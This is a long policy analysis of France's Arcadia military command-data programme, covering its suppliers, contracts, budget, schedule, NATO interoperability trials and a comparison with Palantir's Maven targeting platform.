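Justel said Berthier leaves decisions to commanders. Airbus makes a similar commitment for its own products, writing that responsibility for tactical and strategic decisions "must remain in human hands". Neither statement specifies which decisions it covers or how long a commander has to make them.

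Legrand is more open about where the technology may lead. He wants the Army to identify cases in which it can delegate certain actions entirely to AI. These could include firing at an incoming drone as well as harmless actions such as rerouting network traffic around a broken link. His essay is about data-centric command in general, so it is not evidence of what Arcadia will do, but it shows that a senior figure at one of Arcadia's partner companies does not expect every action to require human approval.

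He also expects automation to shrink some headquarters cells and to change the staff officer's job, with more people managing data and fewer doing routine work. The Army's command posts would be smaller and harder to find, but they would have fewer people to notice when a plan makes no sense.

A commander can keep the formal decision and still lose much of the influence over it. If a staff presents three options that all began as drafts by the same model, the commander may never learn of a fourth. In *La capture silencieuse*, a polemic about software dependence, Colonel Bruno de San Nicolas asks officers whether their teams could plan a complex manoeuvre on a paper map in under 30 minutes if the system failed, and whether the screen's refresh rate sets the pace of their decisions more than their objectives do. He offers no measurements to answer either question, but the Army could easily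 turn the first into a test and run it on staffs before and after a year with Arcadia.

Decentralisation makes the commander's role harder in another way. A brigade that keeps its servers after losing contact with the division still has its data, maps and perhaps its language model. But it can act on them only if the division commander has already told it what it may decide alone.

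## Open architecture: who builds Arcadia, and when

Arcadia's shared records will be useful only if programs from many companies can read and write them. Justel said the system has an open architecture. In the past, he said, the Army would give a system to one manufacturer, which then closed it, owned all the data and handled every later change.

An open architecture usually has parts that connect in an agreed and documented way, so the customer can add or replace one without rebuilding the rest. Companies use the term freely, and Airbus claims an open architecture for its own command product, Fortion Tactical C2, in *Turning Data into Decisions, Faster* (2026). For Arcadia, the term could mean published interfaces, several suppliers, state ownership of data or open source code, and a system can have any one of these without the others.

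### How open Arcadia is

A start-up with a program that finds camouflaged vehicles in drone film can write and test a connection to the Army's hubs on its own if the Army publishes the hubs' interface. If only the maker of the hub software knows the interface, the start-up has to ask that company, which can charge, delay or refuse, and which may sell a competing program.

Justel wants a system where "any manufacturer can plug in", which requires published interfaces, but in the reported briefing he did not point to a specification that companies could already use. A supplier that controls the interface can keep competitors permanently behind by changing it with each release, even if it publishes every version. The Army would be safer if the state held the specification and approved the changes.

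The DGA apparently thinks its usual contracts don't secure this. According to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), the agency has begun a sweeping review of its contract clauses to force suppliers to accept open architectures and systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD. The DGA plans to award the first Arcadia contracts before the end of 2026, so new standard clauses may come too late for them unless it writes similar terms into those contracts individually.

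The evidence that Arcadia will have several suppliers is stronger. Justel named Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus as partners. In November 2026 Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the DGA, confirmed to Reuters that Arcadia would include multiple suppliers (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, published in The Jerusalem Post). La Lettre lists ChapsVision and Systematic, a Danish maker of command software, among Thales's rivals, and reports that the armed forces are keen to open up the programme.

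Having several suppliers protects the Army only if one can replace another. If four companies each make a part that nobody else can make, the Army depends on four companies instead of one, and a delay at any of them can delay the whole system. If each company has a 90% chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%. Thales intends to bid on every layer of Arcadia, so separate competitions could still leave the Army with a single supplier.

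Justel said that everyone should be able to share data "without any notion of exclusive ownership". He was objecting to manufacturers owning the data, but read literally, the phrase would also rule out exclusive ownership by the state. "Everyone" presumably means everyone with permission, since data-centric security depends on access rules. The contracts will have to settle what each side may do with the data.

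Contracts can easily cover raw data, such as a drone's images. They also need to cover the labels that experts add to the images, the tracks that fusion software calculates from them, and any recognition model that a company trains on them. If the state had no right to keep the labels and the model, it could have to repeat the labelling and training when it changed supplier, even if it owned every image.

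The left-wing LFI deputies who wanted a French replacement for Maven raised a similar problem in *Amendement N°376* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026). They write that when the New York police tried to leave Palantir, they discovered that the company owned the tools for processing the data the police had collected. The deputies give no source, and they describe the result as blinding "federal" authorities, although the New York police are a city force. But the problem is real and could arise just as easily with a French supplier. To avoid it, the DGA would need the right to export calculated data in a documented format and the right to keep using trained models after a contract ends. Justel mentioned neither right in the reported briefing.

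Open source code is a much larger commitment, because the licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Justel did not promise it, and an open architecture doesn't require it, since a closed program can have a published interface. The Army may well prefer to keep some code secret, especially the parts that control access. It could instead obtain the source code with the right to modify it, which would help if a supplier went bankrupt or lost interest. Mistral has released the parameters of several language models, so others can run them without the company. That makes those models easier to replace or keep, but it does not open the rest of Arcadia.

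### From Artemis to Arcadia

The French armed forces have already run one competition for a shared data system, Artemis. The DGA began it in November 2017 by asking three teams, led by Atos, Capgemini and Thales, to develop competing designs. Artemis therefore predates the 2022 start date given in the UNDEF reprint of Justel's briefing. In 2021 Atos and Thales set up a joint company, Athea, and in July 2022 the DGA gave Athea the contract for the full system, Artemis.IA.

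Getting from competing designs to the main contract therefore took more than four and a half years, and a competition with three teams ended with one supplier. This is close to the outcome Justel says he wants to avoid, although he didn't mention Artemis when he criticised closed systems.

The forces' gains from Artemis are harder to judge. In a July 2025 strategy in Cols bleus, the French Navy planned to set up data management systems based partly on the Artemis.IA architecture. Three years after the main contract, the Navy evidently considered the design worth reusing. But it still described these systems as future work, which suggests that the fleet did not yet have a shared data layer in general use.

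According to the reprint, Arcadia "builds on" Artemis. This could mean that it reuses the software, the data hubs or just the experience. Reusing software would save time, but the terms of the 2022 contract could then limit how open Arcadia can be. If Athea holds rights over a component, the DGA may need Athea's agreement before another company can modify it.

La Lettre reports that Thales built a contender for Arcadia in five months. Thales had been working on the ministry's data problems since 2017, so it probably spent those months assembling and adapting existing parts more than inventing new ones. A start-up without that background would find it hard to work as quickly.

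### What each company supplies

The four companies Justel named were development partners in June 2026. They had worked with the Army on uses for Arcadia and on the versions it tested, but the DGA had not yet awarded the main contracts. No award appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so it is too early to say who will build the version that enters service.

Thales has the most specific role. In *France prepares Ukraine-inspired kill web for battlefield awareness*, Ruitenberg (2026) reports a briefing at which Gen. Olivier Coquet, head of the Army's technical section, said the Army was already working on a "kill web". This would connect sensors to weapons so that target data can reach a gun by several routes instead of one fixed chain. The Army will first build it around Atlas, an artillery system from Thales, and later extend it to "dynamic targeting", which normally means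 striking targets that appear during an operation. It wants to follow the example of Ukraine's Delta system.

Coquet said the kill web would be part of Arcadia, which is good evidence that Arcadia will support targeting. Justel's briefing had left that open. Coquet did not say whether software would propose the targets. The plan also gives Thales an advantage, because other companies will have to connect to a Thales system to join the first version of the kill web.

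Safran.AI probably contributes image analysis. The company, called Preligens until the engine maker Safran bought it in 2024, specialises in software that detects objects in satellite pictures. Arcadia needs such detections, but Justel did not say which of the company's products Arcadia uses.

Mistral AI develops large language models, so it probably supplies models that search and summarise records. The Army describes Berthier as its own model, and Justel's reported remarks do not make clear whether it is based on a Mistral model. If it is, Mistral's part in Arcadia would be larger than it appears.

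Airbus's role is the least clear. It has sold military information systems since the 1990s, and its Fortion Tactical C2 system covers an operation from planning to execution, with a map and messaging. At the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026, Airbus signed a memorandum with Comand AI, a European start-up, to add the start-up's planning platform, Prevail. Airbus says this combines the reliability of a large company with the speed of a small one, and it wants developers to work alongside soldiers. The combined product could serve as Arcadia's planning tool, or it could equally compete with Arcadia for customers abroad. Airbus's article does not link the product to Arcadia.

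Coquet described Arcadia as a combination of several programmes, and Boursorama calls it a digital ecosystem. It will therefore also need an integrator to set the interfaces, test each new component and decide who is at fault when two components fail to exchange data. An integrator that also sells components has an interest in favouring its own. The state could do the job itself through the DGA, AMIAD or the digital commission, but it would need enough engineers to do so for many years. Neither Justel nor Lahousse named an integrator in their reported remarks. The choice of integrator may well affect Arcadia's openness more than the number of suppliers does.

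### AI contracts that are not Arcadia contracts

Three of the four partners also have general AI agreements with the ministry, which are easy to mistake for Arcadia contracts. Two of these agreements are framework agreements, which set the terms for any later orders. The customer may spend much less than a framework agreement's maximum value.

Airbus (2025) announced one on 10 December 2025. The DGA can spend up to €50 million on adding AI to the weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems that Airbus Defence and Space and Airbus Helicopters deliver to the French armed forces. Rozouvan explains in *Airbus to roll out AI across French Armed Forces information systems* that the first phase concerns Spationav, the French coastal surveillance system, which has little to do with an army corps headquarters.

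Mistral's 2026 agreement is closer to Arcadia. AMIAD had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company in March 2025, which the Ministère des Armées described as a step towards a strategic partnership. According to Gend's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*, a post on an AI vendor's blog, the 2026 agreement gives the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and affiliated bodies, such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA, access to Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD oversees the agreement, and the software is to run on French infrastructure. The armed forces could therefore use Mistral's models in Arcadia without a separate Arcadia contract. But the agreement also covers much that is unrelated to command, so it doesn't show that Mistral has won part of Arcadia.

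Safran.AI has the largest of the three contracts, TORNADE, which ActuIA, a French site on AI, puts at €240 million over seven years. The contract, which the company won under its old name, is for processing satellite data for military intelligence. Detections from TORNADE might one day reach Arcadia's hubs, but the ministry would pay for this work even if Arcadia did not exist. Adding these sums together would therefore not give a useful estimate of Arcadia's cost.

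### Money and parliament

La Lettre calls Arcadia a multi-billion-euro programme, a rough figure that may cover many years and include servers and radios as well as software. By comparison, armed forces minister Catherine Vautrin told senators on 2 June 2026 that France planned to spend more than €1 billion by 2030 on a long-range, ground-launched ballistic missile. If La Lettre is right, Arcadia will eventually cost more than that.

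Vautrin was presenting an update to the military planning law for 2024 to 2030. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral, Séance du mardi 2 juin 2026* (2026) records that the government proposed €36 billion of additional spending, including more than €3.5 billion in 2026. A Senate committee had asked for €50 billion. Vautrin listed the most urgent priorities as munitions, drones, space, electromagnetic warfare and operational innovation. She did not name command software, though Arcadia could perhaps count as operational innovation.

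The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 06 mai 2026, annexe* (2026), which deputies debated a month earlier, does include "command capabilities" among the means of fighting a high-intensity war, after drones, air defence and long-range strikes. This category would cover Arcadia, but also radios, vehicles and headquarters equipment.

LFI's amendment was more specific. It would have written a French alternative to Maven, and possibly to Gotham, into the law's annexed report. The Assemblée rejected it, but the vote is weak evidence about support for Arcadia. The amendment also accused Palantir of taking part in genocide in Gaza, and deputies who wanted French command software could have voted against it for that reason. Others may have thought the commitment unnecessary, because Desmeulles had already announced such a system two weeks before the amendment's date.

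The update became law on 16 August 2026. Article 1 of the French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) approved an annexed report that sets the direction of defence policy. Reports of this kind guide spending, but parliament authorises the money each year in the finance act, so even a firm commitment to Arcadia in the annex would not guarantee its funding. Vautrin told the senators that a budget's real execution depends on whether the state can sustain it each year. It is unclear how much of the €36 billion Arcadia will receive. The digital commission's purchases could also cover some of its costs.

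European funding would have eased the pressure, but La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to obtain it.

### What the essential-security decision changes

On 19 June 2026 Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The Ministère des Armées argues in its press release, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), that ordinary purchasing procedures rarely combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers.

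Under EU law, a government normally has to advertise a large defence contract, state its criteria and treat bidders from all member states equally. Losing bidders can challenge the result. The ministry intends to use exceptional mechanisms that European law allows, which almost certainly means Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms, and withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests. The DGA could then approach a few companies directly, without publishing its requirements. Vautrin said purchases could take weeks instead of months where necessary.

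A minister's declaration does not automatically exempt every AI contract. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly, and a government that relies on it has to show that each purchase needs it. The declaration clarifies France's position in advance and probably makes officials more willing to use the exception, but a losing company could still argue that an ordinary competition would have protected French security just as well.

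It is also uncertain how much of Arcadia the decision covers. The ministry defines defence AI as AI that forms part of systems for using or suppressing force. A kill web that passes targets to artillery clearly fits this definition. A language model that summarises overnight reports is more doubtful, and a hub that stores and copies records may contain no AI. But Vautrin mentioned the conduct of operations as one of the decision's purposes, so the ministry would probably apply it broadly to command software.

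The decision could make Arcadia either more open or less open. Vautrin presented it as a way to bring in new companies faster, especially start-ups, which often can't wait a year for an order. But it would also let officials return to a supplier they already know, with less publicity and fewer opportunities for others to object. It could also make it easier to pass over Systematic because the company is Danish. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision, while the DGA plans to award the Arcadia contracts, so the two will need to agree on when to use the exception. To keep the programme open, the DGA could use the faster procedure for small components and hold a normal competition for the hub software and the integrator's role, where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

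### When Arcadia will be ready

French officers and officials have given several dates for Arcadia since April 2026. These dates refer to different stages, so they conflict less than they appear to.

| Statement | Stage | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Gen. Desmeulles, April 2026 | First availability | Possibly within a few months |
| Gen. Desmeulles, April 2026 | Use in exercises | September 2027 |
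| Lausson, October 2026 | Entry into service | End of 2027 at the earliest |
| Alexandre Lahousse (DGA), November 2026 | First contracts | End of 2026 |
| Alexandre Lahousse (DGA), November 2026 | Version that can deploy in the field | Mid-2027 |

In this sequence, the DGA signs contracts in December, the Army receives a deployable version around June 2027 and uses it in exercises in September, and the software formally enters service at the end of the year or later. Lausson's date is the earliest one possible, so it does not contradict Lahousse's. A force can use software in the field while still correcting faults, training staffs and completing security approval.

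Desmeulles's April statement that the system could be available within a few months fits less well. In C4ISRNet's account, he did not name Arcadia, and he may have meant an early version for his own corps. The Army had tried Arcadia in exercises by June, so some version existed. But if he meant a finished product, his estimate was wrong, since the DGA was still preparing to award contracts seven months after he spoke.

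Lahousse's schedule leaves about six months between the first contracts and a deployable version. Thales developed its contender in five months, which suggests that a company with existing components could meet that schedule. But the DGA wants several suppliers, and each has to connect its product to the others, pass security checks and install the product on hubs in the field. Lahousse promised only "at least some" of the contracts by the end of the year. If the contract for the hub software is not among them, suppliers that depend on that software may have to work with a provisional interface and change their products later.

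The schedule has little slack before September. If the contracts slip by three months and the work still takes six, the deployable version will arrive in the same month as the exercises, leaving no time to train the staffs who will use it. The Army could then use one of its existing test versions, and the exercises would go ahead as planned but would not show whether the new suppliers' products work together.

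A limited version in September 2027 seems achievable, perhaps one that serves a single corps and relies heavily on Thales. It seems much less likely that Arcadia will enter service across all the forces by the end of that year, given how long Artemis took and how many contracts the DGA still has to award. Meeting the September date could make the system less open, because the quickest way to have something ready by summer is to buy the most complete package from one company, and other suppliers would then have to fit that company's design.

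## Interoperability: NATO's standards and Arcadia's trials

The companies building Arcadia have to make their products work together, and Arcadia has to work with the systems of France's allies. A French corps at war would probably command allied divisions and answer to a NATO headquarters that uses Maven. Interoperability, the ability of different forces and their systems to work together, has three levels.

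Suppose a French radar detects an aircraft and Arcadia sends the detection to a Polish headquarters. At the lowest level of interoperability, the Polish system can receive and open the message. At the second level, both systems interpret the message the same way. If the altitude field contains "3,000", both must read it in the same unit, because 3,000 metres is about 9,800 feet. At the third level, both headquarters work from the same picture, so their maps show one aircraft in the same place.

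The third level can fail even when the first two work. If the Polish headquarters has its own radar track of the aircraft, its map may show two aircraft until someone merges the tracks. A less visible error can occur when a system receives its own data back. Suppose Arcadia places the aircraft with a typical error of 200 metres, and the Polish system returns that estimate under a new track number. If Arcadia treats the returned track as independent evidence, it will calculate a typical error of about 141 metres, although nobody has observed anything new. To prevent this, each track has to identify the original sensor in a form that both systems recognise.

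NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) prepares the alliance's future forces and runs its main interoperability test. It counts the transmission of information as interoperability only if the receiving headquarters can understand the information, trust it and act on it.

### Federated Mission Networking

NATO's main tool for reaching that standard is Federated Mission Networking (FMN), a framework of agreed standards and procedures for connecting national networks for a mission. It grew out of the war in Afghanistan, where allied contingents arrived with separate networks and NATO had to build a common one during the campaign. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Starts Now! NATO’s Largest Digital Interoperability Exercise Kicks Off* (2025), the aim now is for countries to connect their networks from the first day.

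Under FMN, each country keeps control of its own equipment. It can bring a complete network, extend one that another country provides, or have its officers use an ally's terminals. France wants to lead a corps, so it needs the first option, which is the most demanding.

The standards cover formats for chat, email, military messages, map overlays and the positions of friendly units. They also cover supporting services such as user directories and synchronised clocks. Written procedures set out how to configure all this and who runs it during the mission.

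NATO and the participating countries issue these requirements in successive packages called spirals. Each spiral adds services or replaces older standards, and countries then need time to buy, install and test what the new spiral requires. In June 2026, NRDC-GR, a NATO corps headquarters in Greece, was validating its systems against Spiral 5 (NRDC-GR, 2026). A claim of FMN compliance means little without the spiral number, because a system that met an early spiral may lack a service that a newer network uses.

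Engineers can test compliance by checking a system's messages against the written specification, for example to see whether every required field is there. They also have to connect the system to other countries' systems, because two products can each follow a standard and still fail to work together, for instance when one leaves an optional field empty and the other needs it. Countries do much of this work at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise in Poland. The Swiss procurement office, armasuisse (2026), used the 2026 exercise to check its systems' compliance with FMN standards.

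### Labels on shared data

Allies also need to control who reads what they share. In Theatrum Belli, Legrand calls it a paradox that a country must protect its own data and follow the need-to-know rule while working openly in a coalition. He proposes data-centric security, which depends on labelling the data.

NATO has one standard for writing a confidentiality label (STANAG 4774) and another for attaching it to data (STANAG 4778). The label identifies whose security policy applies, how secret the data is and which countries may receive it. A digital signature can tie the label to the data, so that the receiving system detects any change to either. If a French drone report is releasable only to Poland and Romania and a Spanish officer requests it, the software compares the label with the officer's nationality and clearance, then refuses the request. The label protects the report only if every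 system that holds it enforces the rule and encryption stops people from opening the file some other way.

A system could meet both labelling standards and still share very little, because the safe rule for combined data is to give it the strictest label of any source. If Arcadia merged a Polish radar track with one from a secret French sensor, the Polish headquarters could not see the improved track, even though its own radar had found the aircraft. Arcadia would have to keep the Polish track separately and continue sharing it. Summaries by Berthier, the Army's language model, raise the same problem. If one of forty reports is for French readers only, the summary is too, unless an officer removes everything that came from that report.

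### The dispute over FMN

At his briefing in early June 2026, Gen. Justel said that several NATO countries, including France, had raised questions about interoperability with Palantir's Maven system. He said France had designed Arcadia to comply with FMN, whereas Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements. UNDEF's reprint of Ruitenberg's report includes replies from Palantir and NATO.

Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that it was working with NATO towards official certification. The company said Maven had proven compliance with two NATO data-security standards, which it called key building blocks of FMN. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters, said that NATO's Maven was compatible and allowed interoperability, but that nations were free to choose their systems.

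These statements conflict less than they first appear to. Palantir concedes in its reply that Maven was not yet certified, and complying with principles is a weaker claim than meeting a specification. But if Maven meets two of FMN's component standards, Justel was wrong to suggest that it had integrated none of the requirements. Palantir's reported reply does not name the two standards. They may well be the two labelling standards, which fit the description. Those would help control who can open a record, but they would not ensure that two systems read its altitude field the same way.

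Justel's claim for Arcadia was also modest, because a system designed to comply may still fail the tests. Neither he nor Palantir specified a spiral in their reported remarks. O'Donnell's word "compatible" could refer to any of the three levels of interoperability.

Col. Arnel David, the American officer who leads SHAPE's Maven team, gave the most concrete evidence for Palantir's side. He said Maven already worked with more than ten NATO systems and that his team was seeking final certification "across all FMN milestones". These integrations are useful because NATO staffs use those systems, but engineers can build a separate gateway for each one without following a common standard. A country with a different national system would then need another gateway. David also expected NATO to declare Maven fully operational very soon. That declaration would be separate from FMN certification and would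 mean NATO judged that it could use the system as planned.

It is unclear whether either system has obtained certification since June. A certificate for Maven would largely answer Justel's technical objection, but not his concern about digital sovereignty. A certificate for Arcadia would have limited value at this stage because the DGA was still preparing the first main contracts in November, and certification of the June version might not apply to the one that enters service.

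FMN matters most if allies keep using different systems. If every ally bought Maven, many problems of format and meaning would disappear, though allies would still have to agree on access rules. Justel said Britain was developing a system similar to Arcadia and discussing how to connect it to Maven. Palantir said it would welcome integration with Arcadia or any other national system. For a French corps under NATO command, a working connection between Arcadia and Maven would probably be more useful than a certificate for either.

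### Dacian Fall

Justel said the Army had already tested Arcadia at Dacian Fall in Romania, presumably in the 2025 edition, the last before he spoke. Agerpres' *Over 5,000 troops from ten NATO allied states to participate* (2025), a Romanian news agency report, gives the dates as 20 October to 13 November and the locations as training ranges in Romania and Bulgaria. The Romanian defence ministry expected over 5,000 troops and 1,200 pieces of equipment.

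The setting suited a test of interoperability. A multinational NATO division headquarters in Bucharest planned and led the exercise, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence. France provided the core of a brigade that included Belgian, Luxembourg and Spanish troops. The brigade's commander, Gen. Maxime Do Tran, told reporters that the French had to show they could "integrate into a NATO division", Space War reported. A brigade in that position has to send reports up to a foreign headquarters and receive orders back, which would test all three levels.

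But the Romanian accounts of the exercise do not mention Arcadia, and Justel did not describe the test in his reported remarks. French officers may have used the software to exchange data with the division, or they may have run it only inside their own command post, alongside their usual system, in which case the trial would not have tested interoperability.

### Orion 26

Orion 26, a much larger French exercise, ran from October 2025 to the end of April 2026. Its main land element tested new command technology and methods for the 1st French Army Corps and the 1st French Division, according to Ebbutt's article for the defence publisher Janes, *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise 'Orion 26'*. In the scenario, a hostile country invades a NATO member and allied forces drive it back.

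Defense News (2026) visited the corps in April, when Gen. Desmeulles was commanding a notional force of 120,000 troops. French, Polish, British, Italian and Spanish headquarters represented the five divisions, and software from the French company Masa simulated the fighting. About 50 people worked in a mobile forward post built around six armoured vehicles. Satellite, radio and mobile networks linked it to a second post further back and a headquarters in Lille. Desmeulles said it was the first time anyone had taken NATO's command networks into the field in this way, since they normally stay inside fixed buildings. The exercise also ran French and NATO chains of command in parallel to expose friction between them, and Desmeulles called the integration "technically quite complex".

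Arcadia's role in this is uncertain. Midway through the exercise, Desmeulles said France would add AI-enabled data processing similar to Maven in the coming months. Justel's statement that the Army tested Arcadia at Orion can still be true, because the Army may have tried an early version with the division or with a few officers at the corps. But the staff that commanded the five divisions probably did not depend on it.

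The corps's layout was also quite different from the one Justel described for Arcadia. Lille housed about 90% of the command staff and the main data infrastructure, whereas Arcadia is meant to spread its data over servers in the field. Public accounts of Orion do not mention the Army cutting the link to Lille to test whether the forward posts could keep working.

During Orion, three lieutenants playing the enemy found the forward command post fairly easily by tracking its electromagnetic emissions and confirming the location with a small drone. Two days later, a decoy post with fake emissions slowed them down. Arcadia's mesh would add to a command post's emissions, so the Army should measure how much easier it makes the post to find.

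The exercise may also have wasted data that Arcadia could have used. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Socialist deputies cite the review of Orion's lessons as saying that the forces did not recover operational data from autonomous systems. They proposed rules for collecting data from drones, radars and other sensors in such exercises, including allies' data, to train defence algorithms. The deputies cited the review to support their own proposal, but if they are right, the Army lost a good source of realistic examples for recognition software.

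### CWIX 2026

CWIX, held at NATO's Joint Force Training Centre in Bydgoszcz from 8 to 26 June 2026, was the trial most directly concerned with interoperability. More than 4,000 people from 46 countries took part, most of them to connect and test systems. The centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) reports more than 600 capabilities and 30,000 tests. Subjects included FMN core services, command across several domains, and targeting.

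If each test involved two capabilities, the tests covered at most about a sixth of the 179,700 possible pairs among the 600 capabilities, though many pairs have no reason to exchange data. Each capability would have taken part in about 100 tests on average. A statement that a country "tested" its system at CWIX could therefore refer to one successful exchange of messages or to a hundred exchanges with a dozen allies.

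France was able to test Arcadia at CWIX, according to a note the Ministère des Armées (2026) sent to journalists on 8 July. The note contains no results. Rear Adm. Vincent Sébastien, head of the ministry's digital strategy division, was to present them the next day, but it is unclear what he reported. NATO Allied Command Transformation wrote that some capabilities at CWIX worked exactly as intended and others revealed integration problems, but it did not name the systems in either group. Neither the ministry's note nor NATO's accounts mention a connection between Arcadia and Maven.

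The NATO Joint Force Training Centre describes CWIX as a controlled environment in which participants can "try-fail-fix" and try again, so finding faults there would not count against Arcadia. But a success at the end of the three weeks is weaker evidence than a success on the first attempt, because engineers may not have three weeks to fix faults in a real operation. France could help its allies judge Arcadia by publishing which spiral it tested against, which countries it exchanged data with and what share of tests worked the first time.

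Even if Arcadia passed 20 out of 20 independent tests of one kind of exchange, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a headquarters that made 500 such exchanges a day would have about 70 failures.

### Jamming and a full corps

CWIX can show whether two systems exchange usable data over a good connection, but much less about how they do over a bad one, because the organisers linked the systems with 8 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and 6 kilometres of copper. Arcadia's posts would depend largely on radio and satellite links that an enemy can jam, and Legrand warns that even the best combat platform becomes useless once its links are jammed. The Orion exercise was a better place to test Arcadia over poor connections. A photograph with Legrand's essay shows a command structure for electromagnetic warfare there, so the exercise may have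 included jamming, but there is no public evidence that anyone jammed Arcadia.

The Army can simulate the load of a full corps without moving 120,000 soldiers. If one soldier in ten carried a device that reported its position every ten seconds, the simulator would have to generate 1,200 reports a second. It could also add enemy vehicles, delays and contradictory reports, but it would leave out many of the problems that occur in the field, such as flat batteries and tired operators who enter the wrong grid reference. It is unclear from the accounts of Orion whether Masa's simulation fed data to Arcadia.

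Justel said France had also held demonstrations of Arcadia for NATO, and that NATO was interested. A demonstration is weaker evidence than a test because the presenter chooses the data and the tasks. The exercises Desmeulles expects in September 2027 would be a better chance to test Arcadia, especially if an allied division took part with its own software and the organisers cut some links without warning.

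NATO's own networks may have changed by then. According to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026), the French admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, presented plans to the 32 allies on 25 November for a "combat cloud" that draws on lessons from Ukraine and should be operational in 2027. The term usually means shared data storage and computing for forces in the field, which would overlap with Arcadia's hubs. France would then have to decide whether Arcadia stays a separate national system that exchanges data with NATO's cloud or keeps some of its data there. Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027, as Lausson reports, but its engineers have to settle the design earlier, possibly before NATO's cloud is ready to test against.

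## Equivalence: how Arcadia compares with Palantir's Maven

French officers call Arcadia their response to Maven, but Palantir has delivered two versions of Maven. The US armed forces have used theirs in a war, while NATO declared its version ready only in June 2026. Arcadia could fall well short of the American version and still match the one NATO staffs use.

### Maven's data model

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of the American version. It draws on unpublished Palantir documents, Pentagon demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so much of its evidence comes from people who built or bought the system. CSIS uses "Maven" for a Pentagon programme that includes several AI projects, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform on which military staffs see the results.

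Maven runs on what Palantir calls the Palantir Platform. The company's product names overlap. Gotham serves intelligence analysts, Foundry serves companies and civilian agencies, and AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform) connects language models to an organisation's data. Maven is probably a military application of the same software, with detection models and targeting screens added. Palantir's Foundry manual is therefore a reasonable guide to how Maven organises data, though the details may differ.

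Palantir's *Core concepts*, a page of that manual, calls the data model an Ontology. An object type defines a kind of entity or event, and each object is one real instance of it. The vehicle that the French drone filmed at the edge of a wood would be an object, with properties such as its position, its type and the probability that the type is labelled correctly. The drone's sighting at 14:05 would be an event, stored as a separate object and connected to the vehicle by a link. Another link could connect the vehicle to an enemy platoon. In an ordinary database, the object type would be a table, the vehicle a row and each property a column.

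The model also includes actions, which set out the changes a user may make and what else happens as a result. An action called "nominate as target" could change the vehicle's status, add it to a list and alert a legal adviser. Functions are code that reads objects and returns an answer, such as which guns have the vehicle in range. Palantir describes objects and links as the semantic part of the model, and actions and functions as the kinetic part. The kinetic part makes the software more than a shared map, because it turns a commander's decision into a record that other programs can use.

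Arcadia needs a model of the same kind. French engineers can build one, but connecting it to real data is slow. According to Manson's reporting, the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. If each source took two engineers a month to connect and check, all 179 would take one engineer about 30 years. France could hire more engineers, but it would also have to persuade the owner of each source to share it.

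### Finding and striking targets

Recognition models from the wider Maven programme search satellite images and live drone video, and the platform draws a yellow box around each possible target. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts then check the labels.

Analysts need to check the detections because false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections when targets are rare. Suppose a program scans a million small pieces of imagery, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. If it finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags one empty piece in a thousand, it will draw 90 correct boxes and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the boxes will contain a launcher. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each box would finish in about nine hours, while checking every piece at that rate would take nearly a year of continuous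 work. However, an analyst who looked only at the boxes would not see the ten launchers that the program missed.

Without such programs, most images would go unseen. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up with Maxar alone would therefore take about 31,000 analysts.

Once an analyst accepts a detection, staff can gather what they know about the target in one file. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023) describes such a file as containing a profile of the target, its location, and the photographs, documents and detections users have attached. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user then compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike the target, and an algorithm ranks the options. The user orders the strike from the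 same screen and watches the result through the sensors.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's software can also run parts of the sequence automatically until a person approves the target, and then complete the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave approval on a phone or tablet. The French Army's planned kill web has a similar purpose, but the Army has said much less about how approval will work.

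### The language-model tools

Maven's users reach language models through AIP. Maven Threads lets them ask questions about documents they upload. Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build small language-model programs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The French Army describes some of the same uses for Berthier.

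Another tool handles the release of intelligence to allies. It tracks requests, has a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search, and sends approved products to partner networks. Arcadia will need a similar tool if French officers are to share Berthier's summaries with allies.

An official at the geospatial agency, whom Manson does not name, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If both figures applied to the whole process, it would be 50 times faster, and a two-hour process would take less than two and a half minutes, including the time a person spends checking the target. If that check alone took ten minutes, the two-hour process could become at most 12 times faster. The official's figures probably apply to particular steps. If they do apply to the whole process, the human checks must have become very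 short.

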